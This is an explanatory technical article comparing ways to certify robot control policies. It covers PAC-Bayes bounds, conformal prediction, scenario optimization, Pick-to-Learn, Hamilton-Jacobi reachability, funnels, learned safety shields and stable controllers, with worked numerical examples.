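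The precision of these bounds depends on the number of examples of the rarer outcome. The arm's best policy fails in about 620 of 5,000 environments, and a bound on missed failures uses only those cases. A better policy fails less often, so a designer needs more environments to certify its failure predictor.

Conformal prediction, another statistical method for setting alarms, needs less data because its slack shrinks as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for these PAC-Bayes bounds. But its usual guarantee is an average over possible training sets. In the researchers' toy problem, conformal predictors met a 5 percent error target on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the fraction of training sets that lead to such a violation, which matters to a designer who has only one training set.

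### What happens to the predictor when the distribution changes

The predictor's certificate does not cover a shift in distribution either. If the predictor was trained only on flights without wind, a drone flying in wind could drift into a cylinder with no warning from the predictor.

The policy and the predictor can be trained on different distributions. If a designer can simulate the new conditions, they can run the old policy there unchanged and train a new predictor to recognize when it fails. This is useful on the occluded courses, where the policy fails more than half the time. If the warning comes in time and the emergency stop always works, the drone crashes only when the predictor misses a failure, so the certificate bounds the expected crash rate at 15.4 percent. The drone would also stop before finishing many of the courses.

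An operator could also use the shift test to monitor the predictor, by comparing its errors in use with its certified error. Missed failures are easy to count because the robot crashes or drops something, but false alarms are harder because stopping the robot prevents anyone from seeing whether it would have failed.

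## How do these certificates compare with the scenario approach?

The scenario approach, which comes from control engineering, also turns a sample of situations into a bound on failures. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi applied it to robust control in 2006, and Campi, Simone Garatti and others have developed the theory since. Like PAC-Bayes, it assumes that the situations are i.i.d. draws from a distribution that may be unknown, so it offers no extra protection against distribution shift. A PAC-Bayes bound loosens as the posterior diverges from the prior, while a scenario bound loosens as more of the sampled situations determine the design.

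### Designing against sampled constraints

The designer draws N scenarios, such as gusts, loads or road conditions. Each scenario constrains the design, and the designer looks for the design that minimizes an objective while satisfying all N constraints. The classical theory covers convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. The bound limits the violation probability V, the chance that the finished design violates the constraint of a new scenario.

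For a design with d decision variables, the main theorem states that

P( V > ε ) ≤ Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. Setting the right-hand side equal to delta and solving for ε gives the certified violation rate.

Suppose an engineer wants the shortest following distance that would have prevented a crash in all of 1,000 random braking trials. The distance is the only decision variable, so d is 1 and the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^1,000. With 99 percent confidence, a new trial needs a longer distance at most 0.46 percent of the time. This bound rises to about 1.9 percent with 10 decision variables, 6.7 percent with 50, and 12.3 percent with 100.

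The same sum gives the exact binomial limit for a design fixed in advance that then failed d − 1 of N tests. Optimizing ten numbers against 1,000 scenarios therefore gives the same bound as testing a fixed design 1,000 times and seeing nine failures.

The reason is the support constraints, which are those whose removal would change the optimal design. A convex problem has at most d of them, as *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) explains. In the braking example, the only support constraint comes from the trial with the longest stopping distance. If one more scenario is added to the N and violates the current design, it must be a support constraint of the enlarged problem. All N + 1 scenarios are equally likely to be support constraints, so the chance of a violation is at most d/(N + 1), or about 1 percent for 10 variables and 1,000 scenarios. This is an average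 over samples, and the 1.9 percent bound is higher because it also allows for unlucky samples.

According to *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019), the formula is exact when the problem always has exactly d support constraints and conservative otherwise.

Few robot policies fit this theory, because obstacle avoidance is not convex. For example, one steering rule may pass a cylinder on the left and another on the right, but the average of the two rules hits the cylinder.

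### Counting the constraints that determined the design

A design with ten variables may have only three support constraints. Later results let the designer solve the problem first, count the support constraints, and base the bound on that count. They also cover non-convex designs by treating the support constraints as a compression of the data, meaning a subset that would give the same solution.

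These bounds require a property called preference. If a rule selects a subset T from a dataset, it must also select T after someone removes any of the unselected data. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give the bound as the value of ε that solves

C(N, k) · (1 − ε)^(N−k) = (delta / N) · Σ C(m, k) · (1 − ε)^(m−k), summed from m = k to N − 1

where k is the size of the selected subset. With N = 1,000 and delta = 0.01, three support constraints give a bound of 1.3 percent, and ten give 2.5 percent. The second figure is higher than the 1.9 percent from the convex formula because the new equation has to hold for every possible count, without a limit fixed in advance.

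Paccagnan and Tirlea also proved that this bound is the tightest possible using preference alone. They constructed selection rules for which the probability of exceeding it is arbitrarily close to delta. A tighter bound therefore has to use another property of the problem, such as convexity.

Engineers may also accept a few violations in return for a better objective value. An earlier theorem for convex problems allows them to discard r scenarios after seeing the data. It extends the binomial sum to r + d − 1 and multiplies it by C(r + d − 1, r), which grows quickly with r. With 1,000 scenarios and 10 variables, discarding 20 scenarios raises the bound from 1.9 to about 7.4 percent.

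Campi and Garatti's *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) accounts for violations with a smaller increase in the bound. Its bound is the training error plus the selected subset's share of the data, plus a margin. In the equation above, k therefore counts both the selected and the violated scenarios. For a preferent rule with 10 selected scenarios and 20 violations, k is 30 and the bound is about 5.2 percent.

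### How Pick-to-Learn works

Most algorithms that train neural networks use all the data and do not compress it. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, introduced a procedure that turns any learning algorithm into a preferent compression. The designer supplies the algorithm, a pass-or-fail test, a ranking of how badly a policy fails on each example, and an initial policy. For a robot, an example would be one environment. The procedure then repeats three steps:

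1. It tests the current policy on every example that it has not yet selected.
2. If the policy passes on all of them, it stops and returns that policy.
3. Otherwise, it adds the worst failure to the selected set, trains a new policy on that set, and returns to the first step.

The number of selected examples is then k in the compression bound. With 1,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, the bound certifies a failure rate of at most 2.5 percent when 10 examples are selected and at most 7.8 percent when 50 are selected.

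The procedure has the preference property because it always selects the worst remaining example, so removing examples it never selected would not change its choices. If the final policy fails on a new example, the procedure would have selected that example had it been in the dataset. The failure rate is therefore at most the probability that a new example changes the selection, and the compression bound limits that probability. This argument makes no assumption about the learning algorithm, so it holds even for stochastic gradient descent that stops far from the best solution.

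As *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) points out, the original procedure stops only when no failures remain outside the selected set. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents P2L+, a version that can stop earlier, for instance after a fixed number of selections. The designer then sets k to the number of selected examples plus the number of remaining failures.

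### Results on control problems

The 2025 study compares the scenario approach directly with PAC-Bayes on a benchmark from Boroujeni et al. A controller with two adjustable numbers steers a one-dimensional system for nine steps under random disturbances. A run fails if its total cost exceeds 4. PAC-Bayes used a uniform prior over a grid of 10,000 controllers. The table shows averages over 10,000 repetitions with 128 training runs each, at 99 percent confidence.

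| | Pick-to-Learn | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Certified failure rate | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Estimated true failure rate | 16.4% | 17.9% |

Both bounds apply to a single controller. Paccagnan and colleagues used Olivier Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound, which covers one draw from the posterior. Another form of the bound would probably not have reversed the result. With 128 runs and a training cost of 16.4 percent, the KL-inverse bound would be about 32 percent even if the posterior equalled the prior. A better prior could not remove this gap between the training cost and the bound, because it comes from the term log(2√N/delta), which is large relative to N.

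Some failures in the benchmark are unavoidable. A bound of 29.4 percent implies that Pick-to-Learn selected about 21 of the 127 runs left after initialization, or 16.5 percent. This is almost the same as the true failure rate, so the procedure seems to have selected the runs its controller could not handle and few others.

In another experiment, a simulated drone had to reach a target in gusty air without entering forbidden regions. The comparison method builds a family of simplified models that contains the true system with high confidence, and plans for the worst model in that family. With 50 recorded gust sequences, it certified an average success rate of 38 percent, while Pick-to-Learn certified more than 64 percent. Pick-to-Learn used the same planning method but could set the confidence much looser, because its guarantee comes from the selected examples and does not depend on the models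 being right.

Paccagnan and colleagues also certified a neural network that guides two simulated robots through a narrow opening. Only the starting positions were random. Boroujeni and her co-authors had used this task without reporting a risk bound, which Paccagnan and colleagues attribute to the amount of computation PAC-Bayes requires. In another set of experiments, they used Pick-to-Learn with 10,000 samples to design controllers for systems with uncertain physical parameters. As the uncertainty grew, the standard convex method eventually failed to find a controller, while the Pick-to-Learn design continued to suppress disturbances well. They also used Pick-to-Learn to estimate reachable sets.

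None of these problems involves a camera, hardware or contact with objects, so the results do not show how many examples Pick-to-Learn would select for a robot grasping mugs or crossing a furnished room.

### A comparison on handwritten digits

The 2023 study compared Pick-to-Learn with PAC-Bayes and with a held-out test set. A network had to classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. Each method received 1,000 images and could use some of them for pretraining. The researchers repeated the experiment on 60 separate sets of images. The table gives averages for the split that produced each method's lowest bound, at 96.5 percent confidence.

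| Method | Certified error | Error on 10,000 new images | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 14.3% | 7.2% | 2 min 1 s |
| PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% | 4 min 1 s |
| Held-out test set | 12.9% | 7.9% | 5 s |

Pick-to-Learn gave a lower bound than PAC-Bayes and produced the best classifier, whose error matched that of a network trained on all 1,000 images. The held-out test set gave the lowest bound of all, in a few seconds. Paccagnan and colleagues note that the PAC-Bayes networks performed about as well as those trained with a test set held back. In their view, PAC-Bayes used the data left after pretraining mostly to certify the network and hardly to improve it.

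Pick-to-Learn's developers ran both comparisons on small datasets, where fixed terms in the bounds matter most. No one appears to have compared the two methods on the robot tasks for which PAC-Bayes certificates exist.

### The two methods on the same terms

| | PAC-Bayes | Convex scenario program | Pick-to-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bound covers | Average over randomly drawn policies | One design | One policy |
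| Quantity bounded | Average cost between 0 and 1 | Chance of violating a constraint | Chance of failing a test |
| What loosens the bound | Divergence from the prior | Decision variables or support constraints | Selected examples |
| Computation | One training run, then many policy draws | One convex program | One training run per selected example |
| If no policy always succeeds | Training cost rises | No solution unless the designer relaxes the constraints | More selected examples, or remaining failures added to the count |

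The scenario methods certify the policy that the operator will install, for which PAC-Bayes needs a disintegrated bound.

PAC-Bayes applies more directly to graded costs, such as the unfinished share of a drone's flight. Pick-to-Learn needs a threshold that separates success from failure, but the designer can certify several thresholds for the same policy by dividing delta among them. Paccagnan and colleagues did this for ten cost levels on the one-dimensional system, and all ten bounds hold together with 90 percent confidence.

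Such bounds also limit the average cost. Suppose a drone's cost exceeds 0 in at most 40 percent of flights, 0.25 in at most 25 percent, 0.5 in at most 15 percent and 0.75 in at most 5 percent. The average cost is then at most a quarter of the sum of these rates, or about 0.21. The 40 percent bound would also limit the share of flights that end in a collision, which the drone certificate by Veer and Majumdar does not do.

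The convex formula depends on the number of parameters, which makes it useless for a neural network. The drone's network had 13,943 weights, so with 1,000 tunnels the formula would give no information even if the problem were convex. Pick-to-Learn avoids this dependence, and PAC-Bayes does too if the posterior stays close to a good prior. Pick-to-Learn has no prior distribution, but its initial policy plays a similar role. If that policy is poor, the method selects more examples and the bound is looser, though still valid. On the digits, Pick-to-Learn with 10 percent of the images for pretraining gave a bound comparable to the best PAC-Bayes bound, which used 60 percent.

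Retraining can be a serious obstacle for Pick-to-Learn. Training the drone's prior took about 22 hours, so selecting 80 tunnels would take about 73 days if every round started from scratch. Starting each round from the previous policy would shorten this considerably, and a variant of the procedure adds several examples per round. In the digit experiment, however, PAC-Bayes took twice as long as Pick-to-Learn.

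### What happens on the obstacle courses?

The ground vehicle is a harder test for the scenario methods because its learned policies collide on about 8 percent of courses. A scenario program that requires a collision-free run on all 1,000 courses would probably have no solution among the 50 policies. PAC-Bayes handles this case without modification because collisions only raise the training cost. If the policy chosen from the 50 collides on 80 of the 1,000 courses, PAC-Bayes bounds its collision probability at 13.0 percent.

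Retraining would take almost no computation for Pick-to-Learn here, because the designer already has the results of all 50 policies on all courses. Its bound depends on which courses cause the collisions. If every policy collides on the same 80 courses, the procedure has to select all 80 before it can stop. If it selects no others, the bound is 11.4 percent, which is lower than the PAC-Bayes bound.

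But every policy collides on all 80 of those courses, so collision counts on them cannot separate a good policy from a bad one. The learning algorithm would need a finer measure of performance, such as the time before a collision, and even that would favour policies that do well on impossible courses. A poorly chosen policy then fails on ordinary courses, which the procedure must also select.

The 50 policies may also fail on different courses. A new policy that handles the selected courses may then collide on others that the previous policy crossed safely, so the selected set keeps growing. If it reaches 200 courses, the bound is 24.9 percent.

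P2L+ avoids this by stopping early. The next table assumes that the final policy collides on 8 percent of the unselected courses, however many courses the procedure selects.

| Selected courses | Collisions on the rest | Certified collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79 | 12.4% |
| 20 | 78 | 13.5% |
| 50 | 76 | 16.7% |
| 100 | 72 | 21.8% |

P2L+ therefore beats the PAC-Bayes bound of 13.0 percent only if it finds a good policy from little more than ten courses. These would be the worst failures at each selection step, so they may not represent ordinary courses well. The designer must also fix the number of selections in advance or accept a looser bound. Trying ten different numbers with the same overall confidence would raise the bound from 12.4 percent to about 13.1 percent.

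Pick-to-Learn is most attractive when a policy can succeed almost everywhere after learning from a few hard examples. When many failures are unavoidable, its advantage over PAC-Bayes is small and may disappear.

### Testing a finished policy on fresh environments

A designer can also skip both methods and test the finished policy on environments not used in training. Ren and colleagues' policies grasped 492 of 500 test mugs. The exact binomial calculation puts the 99 percent upper limit on their failure rate at about 3.45 percent, half the certified 7.0 percent. The certificate covers resized copies of the training mugs, whereas the test mugs had other base shapes, but a new test of 500 resized copies would give a similar limit if the policies did equally well on them. Direct testing can give a lower limit even when the total number of environments is fixed. The vehicle's policies trained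 on 100 courses had a true collision rate of 8.7 percent. Testing them on another 900 courses at that rate would give a limit of about 11.1 percent, compared with the 12.1 percent that PAC-Bayes certified from all 1,000.

A PAC-Bayes certificate lets the designer use every environment for both training and certification, though the bound is looser. This matters when environments are scarce, as scanned homes are, and when a policy trained on only some of them would be noticeably worse. If the first result is disappointing, the designer can also adjust the posterior and recompute the bound on the same environments, whereas retraining after a held-out test requires new test environments or a correction for the repeated attempts.

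## How do these certificates compare with reachability analysis?

Reachability analysis starts from equations for the robot's motion instead of a sample of environments. Given a limit on the disturbances, it computes which states the robot can get to, or from which states it can always avoid a collision. The result holds for every state in the computed set and for the worst disturbance within the limit, which is a stronger guarantee than a bound on an average. However, the designer needs a model of everything that affects the motion, including where the obstacles are.

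### How Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the form of reachability analysis that researchers have combined most directly with PAC-Bayes bounds. It needs a model of the dynamics, a limit on the disturbances and a set of unsafe states. A function g(s), which is negative at safe states and zero or positive at unsafe ones, describes the unsafe set. For a robot among obstacles, g can be minus the distance to the nearest obstacle.

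The value V(s) is the highest g that the robot will meet from state s onwards if its controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance acts as badly as possible. For a robot that moves in time steps, it satisfies

V(s) = max{ g(s), min over actions a of max over disturbances w of V( f(s, a, w) ) }

where f gives the next state. A program starts with V = g and applies this rule to every state until the values stop changing. Each pass looks one step further ahead. As *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, the sign of the value shows whether the robot can stay safe for all future time, and its size serves as a safety margin.

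Take a robot driving straight at a wall. It can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and a slope or a gust can take away up to 0.5 of that. In the worst case it brakes at 2.5, so from speed v it needs v²/5 metres to stop. At a distance x from the wall, the value is

V = v²/5 − x

At 2.5 metres per second, the stopping distance is 1.25 metres. From 2 metres away the value is −0.75, so the robot can always stop at least 75 centimetres short of the wall. From 1 metre away the value is +0.25, and the worst disturbance causes a collision whatever the controller does.

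The calculation also yields a controller that brakes fully when the value gets close to zero. Until then, any other policy can drive. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this arrangement the least restrictive control law, or shielding. A backup policy overrides the task policy only when a safety filter classifies the proposed action as dangerous.

The main obstacle is computation. With 100 grid values for each number in the state, the braking example has 10,000 grid points. A drone whose state has 12 numbers would have 10²⁴. Designers therefore often simplify the model and leave the details of the motion to a lower-level controller. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) does this for a real four-legged robot, which has to switch between ways of moving, for example to crawl under an overhang. The robot passed all the obstacles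 without a collision in both runs described, one with a model-based walking controller and one with a learned controller. Two runs provide very little evidence about the failure rate, but the safety claim is based on the model, not the trials. The claim applies to the robot only to the extent that the walking controller follows the planner's commands, which the learned controller did better.

### Every state or the average environment

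The PAC-Bayes certificate for the ground vehicle bounded its expected collision rate over new courses at 12.1 percent, without identifying the dangerous courses. For a single course with known cylinders, reachability analysis would sort every starting state into those from which the vehicle can always avoid a collision and those from which it cannot. This result needs no confidence parameter because the calculation does not depend on a random sample. But the sets of safe and unsafe states apply only to that course, so someone has to locate the cylinders in each new course and compute the sets again.

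The two methods can also give different results for the same robot. Suppose it approaches the wall at 2.5 metres per second and starts braking 1.1 metres away. Reachability analysis rejects this state because the worst-case stopping distance is 1.25 metres. Without disturbance, though, the robot stops after 1.04 metres. If strong disturbances occur in one run out of 1,000, the robot stops safely in the other 999, and a PAC-Bayes certificate would reflect this low failure rate.

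An assumed limit that is too low causes the opposite error. If the real disturbance reaches 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance grows to 1.56 metres. A robot that starts braking 1.3 metres from the wall then hits it, even though the analysis classified it as safe. A certificate computed from trials with the real disturbances would have reflected those collisions.

The two methods also differ in what they examine. The value function in reachability analysis describes the best possible controller, so a negative value means that some controller can avoid a collision from that state. The trained policy may still crash from there unless a shield overrides it.

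### Why cameras make the analysis hard

Reachability analysis of a camera-based policy requires knowing what the policy will do in every state. That depends on the camera image, which in turn depends on the walls, furniture, light and anything else in view. Nobody has equations that predict those images in a place the robot hasn't seen, such as a new kitchen.

One way to apply reachability analysis to camera images is to turn them into a map first. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Bajcsy and colleagues that builds a map from the onboard camera and solves the reachability problem again at each step. The guarantee then depends on the map's accuracy. If the camera misses a glass door, the computed safe set includes states from which the robot will hit it.

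Alternatively, the designer can assume a limit on the perception error and treat the error as one more disturbance. If the braking robot's distance estimate is never off by more than 30 centimetres, the robot stops in time by braking whenever the estimate falls to 1.55 metres. The mathematics is simple, but the 30-centimetre limit has to hold in every building the robot enters. A limit measured in a sample of buildings holds only with some probability, so the worst-case guarantee becomes a statistical one.

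A learned image generator replaces the missing equations with a neural network that takes the robot's state and some random numbers and produces an image. The designer can chain this network to the controller to get a single function from state to action, then compute reachable sets for it. The analysis covers every image the generator can produce, but the real camera may produce others. Suppose a designer draws 1,000 real images independently and the generator can match all of them. With 99 percent confidence, the generator fails to match at most 0.46 percent of images from the same source. But a robot that uses 200 images per run could encounter an image the generator can't match in as many as 92 percent of its runs.

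Reachability analysis can also supply training examples instead of a guarantee. Hsu and colleagues discuss work by Li and colleagues in which an expert solves a reachability problem and a visual policy learns to copy the result. The robot needs no camera model when in use, but the policy may copy the expert badly, and a guarantee for the expert does not apply to the policy.

### Learned reachable sets and sampled states

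When the state has too many numbers for a grid, a neural network can approximate the value function. The usual training rule adds a discount factor γ below 1, which makes the repeated calculation converge. For an action a in state s, the rule of Hsu and colleagues is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · max{ g(s), min over next actions a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

where s′ is the next state. With a small γ, the network learns only about immediate danger. As γ approaches 1, the rule approaches the undiscounted one. Hsu and colleagues start at 0.8 and raise γ gradually.

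The network's values are approximate, so the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. If the network outputs −0.1 for a state whose true value is +0.1, the robot can enter that state and be unable to avoid a collision. This can happen even when the average error is close to zero, because it takes only one value with the wrong sign.

Albert Lin and Somil Bansal recover a probabilistic guarantee by testing sampled states, using the scenario approach and conformal prediction. In outline, such a test draws N states at random and simulates the robot from each one with the learned controller and an unfavorable disturbance. It then shrinks the learned safe set by the smallest margin that excludes every sampled state that led to a collision. The margin is the only number chosen from the data, so the scenario bound for one decision variable applies. The designer can also tolerate a few collisions, which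 keeps the set larger but loosens the bound. The figures below follow from the binomial formula at 99 percent confidence.

| Sampled states | Bound with no collisions inside the set | Bound with 10 collisions inside the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.046% | 0.20% |
| 100,000 | 0.0046% | 0.020% |

Each bound limits the share of all states, drawn in the same way, that are in the shrunken set and still lead to a collision. If the set contains a tenth of all states, the fraction of its states that lead to a collision can be as high as ten times the bound.

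Bounds this low are practical because sampling states takes very little computation. The samples are also known to be independent, since the designer chooses the distribution and a computer draws from it. But they are samples of states, not environments, so a hundred thousand states from one simulated room give no information about a second room.

The share of states that are dangerous can differ from the share of runs that encounter them. If the remaining dangerous states lie in a doorway that the robot uses every day, it may meet them far more often than their number suggests. Finding the worst disturbance for each state is also an optimization problem in itself, and if the test simulates a milder one, a state can pass even though a worse gust would cause a crash.

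### Funnels for the wind, PAC-Bayes for the obstacles

Some researchers combine the two methods, using reachability analysis for the robot's dynamics and the wind, and PAC-Bayes for the layout of unseen places.

Funnels link PAC-Bayes certificates to reachability analysis. A funnel is a region around a planned movement that the robot cannot leave if it starts inside the funnel's inlet and the disturbance stays within its limit. Majumdar and Tedrake (2017), in *Funnel libraries for real-time robust feedback motion planning*, tested a library of funnels on a small fixed-wing aeroplane that avoided obstacles at about 12 miles per hour. Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, used a neural network to choose among funnels and certified its choices with a PAC-Bayes bound.

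Their method changes how a rollout receives its cost. In each training environment, the program runs the policy without any disturbance but counts a collision as soon as any part of a funnel touches an obstacle, even if the robot's own path stays clear. The funnel contains every path that an admissible disturbance could cause, so for every disturbance w

cost of the rollout under w ≤ cost of the funnel sequence

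A PAC-Bayes bound on the expected funnel cost therefore also bounds the expected cost under the worst disturbance. The robot may follow one movement with another only if every possible end state of the first lies in the inlet of the second. The study's formula requires this, but the accompanying text reverses the inclusion, probably by mistake.

Two simulations tested the method. In the first, a car travelled at 10 metres per second on a five-lane highway among slower vehicles. It could keep its lane or change lanes to the left or right, and disturbances pushed it sideways by up to 1 metre per second. In the second, a drone with a depth camera chose among seven movements to cross a field of 50 cylinders. The simulated wind changed its acceleration by at most 0.1 metres per second squared in each direction, about 1 percent of gravity, and twisted it slightly. Each bound used 4,000 environments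 and 40 policies drawn from a learned prior, at 99 percent confidence.

| Planner | Certified cost | Estimated true cost, no disturbance | Estimated true cost, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, with funnels | 16.23% | 13.77% | 14.44% |
| Car, without funnels | 16.66% | 15.78% | 17.38% |
| Drone, with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

Without funnels, the car's certificate held on undisturbed roads but failed under disturbances, as expected, since the bound did not cover them. Training with funnels also produced a better planner, perhaps because it learned to leave more room.

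Gurgen and colleagues define the cost as the share of planned movements (10 for the car and 14 for the drone) that the robot does not complete before a collision. The bounds therefore apply to average progress, not the collision rate, as with the earlier drone certificates.

A more serious gap is that the funnel cost covers only the sequence of movements that the policy picked in still air. A disturbance that shifts the drone within its funnel also changes the depth image slightly, and the network may then give the highest score to another movement, whose funnel the program never checked against the obstacles. Gurgen and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances can change the choice, but they argue that this is no major problem because the drone stays close to its planned path and sees nearly the same image. That is plausible most of the time, but it is not a proof, because a tiny change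 in the image can change the choice when two scores are nearly equal.

The drone's results suggest that some disturbed flights did leave the funnels that the program checked. The certified bound of 19.7 percent implies that the average funnel cost in training was about 16 to 17 percent. If every disturbed flight had stayed within its funnel, the average measured cost should have been no higher than that, apart from sampling error. It was 19.0 percent, and a difference of at least two points is more than chance would normally produce with 4,000 courses. The bound held, but perhaps only because it includes slack for sampling error. Closing the gap would require showing that the network makes the same choice for every image it could receive within a funnel, which brings back the problem of analysing a camera-based policy.

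### A learned shield with a PAC-Bayes bound

Hsu and colleagues combine the methods differently, giving the robot a performance policy that heads for the target and a backup policy that keeps away from obstacles. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the highest value g will reach after a proposed action. Since g depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle, this value indicates how close the robot will come. If the estimate is above a threshold set slightly below zero, the backup policy takes over.

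The policies train in two stages before the robot enters real buildings. In the "Sim" stage, they practise in widely randomized simulated rooms, where collisions do no harm. The performance policy also receives a latent variable, as in the work on imitation by Ren and colleagues, and an additional reward trains it to take different routes for different latent values. The distribution of the latent variable becomes the PAC-Bayes prior. In the "Lab" stage, the network weights stay fixed and only this distribution changes, using new environments that resemble those where the robot will be used. The shield remains active throughout. The bound comes from the Lab environments, which were also simulated in these experiments.

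The critic learns from near misses because it receives the robot's distance from obstacles at every step. Two earlier methods, SQRL and Recovery RL, train their critics on whether a collision occurred, so those critics learn little until the robot crashes. Compared with them, the new method reduced collisions by 4 to 77 percent during Lab training, depending on the setting, and by 26 to 54 percent in tests afterwards.

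The hardest setting used realistic room layouts and furniture from the 3D-FRONT dataset. The robot's only inputs were colour images and the distance and direction to its target. Hsu and colleagues report that adding the shield in this setting raised the certified rate of reaching the target safely from 36.6 to 78.6 percent, and the certified rate of avoiding collisions from 36.7 to 79.4 percent. They summarize the bounds across all their settings as 70 to 90 percent, with 99 percent confidence.

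The published 78.6 percent may be the measured success rate, with the certified rate somewhat lower. The same figure appears in the study as the average success rate in tests in this setting, with the threshold that worked best. A certified rate should normally be several points below the measured one. Even with 1,000 Lab environments and no divergence from the prior, certifying 78.6 percent would require about 84 percent success in training. The shield's benefit is large in either case.

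The threshold also affects how often the robot succeeds. At −0.05, the robot passed close to obstacles and succeeded in 67.8 percent of tests. At −0.15, it succeeded in 76.2 percent, but in one illustrated run the backup policy steered it away from its target and then into trouble near a wall. A shield built from an exact value function would never do this, but Hsu and colleagues found that their learned shield's backup policy sometimes failed to keep the robot safe in tight rooms.

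The PAC-Bayes bound covers these mistakes too, since it is based on the results of the whole system, including the shield. The main attraction of the combination is that the designer gets the benefit of reachability analysis in training without having to trust the learned critic. But the certificate does not provide a worst-case guarantee. Hsu and colleagues describe it as an average over environments of the worst-case safety in each. "Worst-case" refers to the most dangerous moment of a run, not the worst disturbance, because their training rule contains no opposing disturbance. Any bound on the share of runs with a collision has the same property.

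In the hardware trials, a four-legged robot with a colour camera ran three times in each of ten real indoor spaces, with a new draw of the latent variable each time. Hsu and colleagues report that their method performed best of those they tried on the robot, and they regard the results as support for the guarantee, but 30 runs can give only modest support. Even if all 30 were independent, the robot would have to succeed in at least 29 for the 95 percent interval for its success rate to lie above 78.6 percent. Runs in the same room are not independent, and if each room counts as one trial, ten rooms without a failure would put the lower end of the interval at 69 percent. The real rooms were also not random draws from the 3D-FRONT layouts, so the trials test how well the policies transfer more than they test the bound.

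### Controllers that are stable by construction

A third combination guarantees stability rather than obstacle avoidance, meaning that limited disturbances cannot make the robot's motion grow without limit. *A PAC-Bayesian Framework for Optimal Control with Stability Guarantees* (Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2024) restricts the prior and the posterior to controllers that are stable for any parameter values, so the PAC-Bayes bound has to cover only the average cost.

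The construction requires an exact model f of a system that is already stable, or that a simpler controller has stabilized. At each step, the controller subtracts the predicted state from the measured one, which leaves the disturbance:

estimated disturbance = measured state − f( past states, past actions )

The controller feeds these estimates into a neural network that turns them into actions. With an exact model, the estimates do not depend on the controller's actions, so the network cannot amplify its own errors through feedback. The whole system is then stable if and only if the network is stable, and certain architectures are stable for every choice of weights. If the model is wrong, the estimates depend on the actions and the proof no longer applies.

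Stability in this sense means that a disturbance of finite total size, by a chosen measure, produces motion of finite size. It does not specify how large that motion will be, so a stable robot can still drive into an area it should avoid. The theory also excludes some common noise models. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, the extended version of this work, notes that it does not cover independent Gaussian noise at every step, because such noise never dies out and has no upper limit.

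Each data point in these bounds is a sequence of disturbances rather than an environment. The certificate covers new disturbances of the same kind for a single known system and task. The extended version bounds the true cost from below as well as above.

The cost also needs an upper limit. The 2024 study replaces an unlimited cost L with

C · tanh( L / γ )

which grows almost in proportion to L at first and then levels off at C. In this formula, γ sets where the levelling off begins and is not a discount factor. With C = 1, suppose the certified average of the new cost is 0.10. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the original cost can reach γ in at most 13 percent of runs. But the average of the original cost has no bound, because a run that costs a thousand times γ counts as 1, hardly more than a run that costs three times γ.

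*A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (Luo, Pu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this cap and doesn't need an exact model. It treats the system as a random draw, such as one unit from a production line where every unit differs slightly. The designer records the behaviour of a sample of units and gets a bound on the expected quadratic cost for a new one. In numerical tests, the learned controllers did about as well as the best controller computed from the true equations.

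The bound still requires known limits on every entry of the matrices that describe the systems and on how strongly the noise can vary. It also becomes very loose over long runs. One of its terms is the divergence plus a logarithm, divided by a number λ. The theorem requires λ to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps T, in proportion to 1/ρ^(2T), where ρ is an upper limit on how much the state can grow per step. With ρ = 1.5 and 20 steps, ρ^(2T) is about 11 million. As the theorem stands, more data cannot compensate, because this term does not depend on the number of recorded units. Restricting the method to short runs or strongly damped systems keeps the term small.

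### What each certificate assumes, covers and leaves out

| Certificate | Assumes | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes control | i.i.d. environments, costs between 0 and 1 | Average cost in new environments from the same distribution | Individual environments, shifts in distribution |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Exact dynamics, a limit on disturbances, known unsafe states | Every state in the safe set, under the worst admissible disturbance | Unmapped obstacles, larger disturbances, most camera-based policies |
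| Learned reachable set with sampled states | A simulator, i.i.d. states, a good search for the worst disturbance | All but a small share of states in the set | Which states fail, other environments |
| Funnels with PAC-Bayes | Known dynamics, a limit on disturbances, i.i.d. environments, unchanged choices under disturbance | Average progress in new environments, under the worst admissible disturbance | The collision rate, choices that change with the image |
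| Learned shield with PAC-Bayes | i.i.d. Lab environments | Average rates of success and of collision-free runs, including the shield's errors | Worst disturbances, the gap between simulator and robot |
| Stable controllers with PAC-Bayes | An exact model of a stable system, i.i.d. disturbance sequences, a capped cost | Stability of every candidate, average capped cost of the one installed | Obstacles and new environments, errors in the model |
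| PAC-Bayes for unknown linear systems | Linear dynamics, limits on the matrices and the noise, i.i.d. systems | Average quadratic cost on a new system of the same kind | Nonlinear robots, long runs of systems that can grow quickly |
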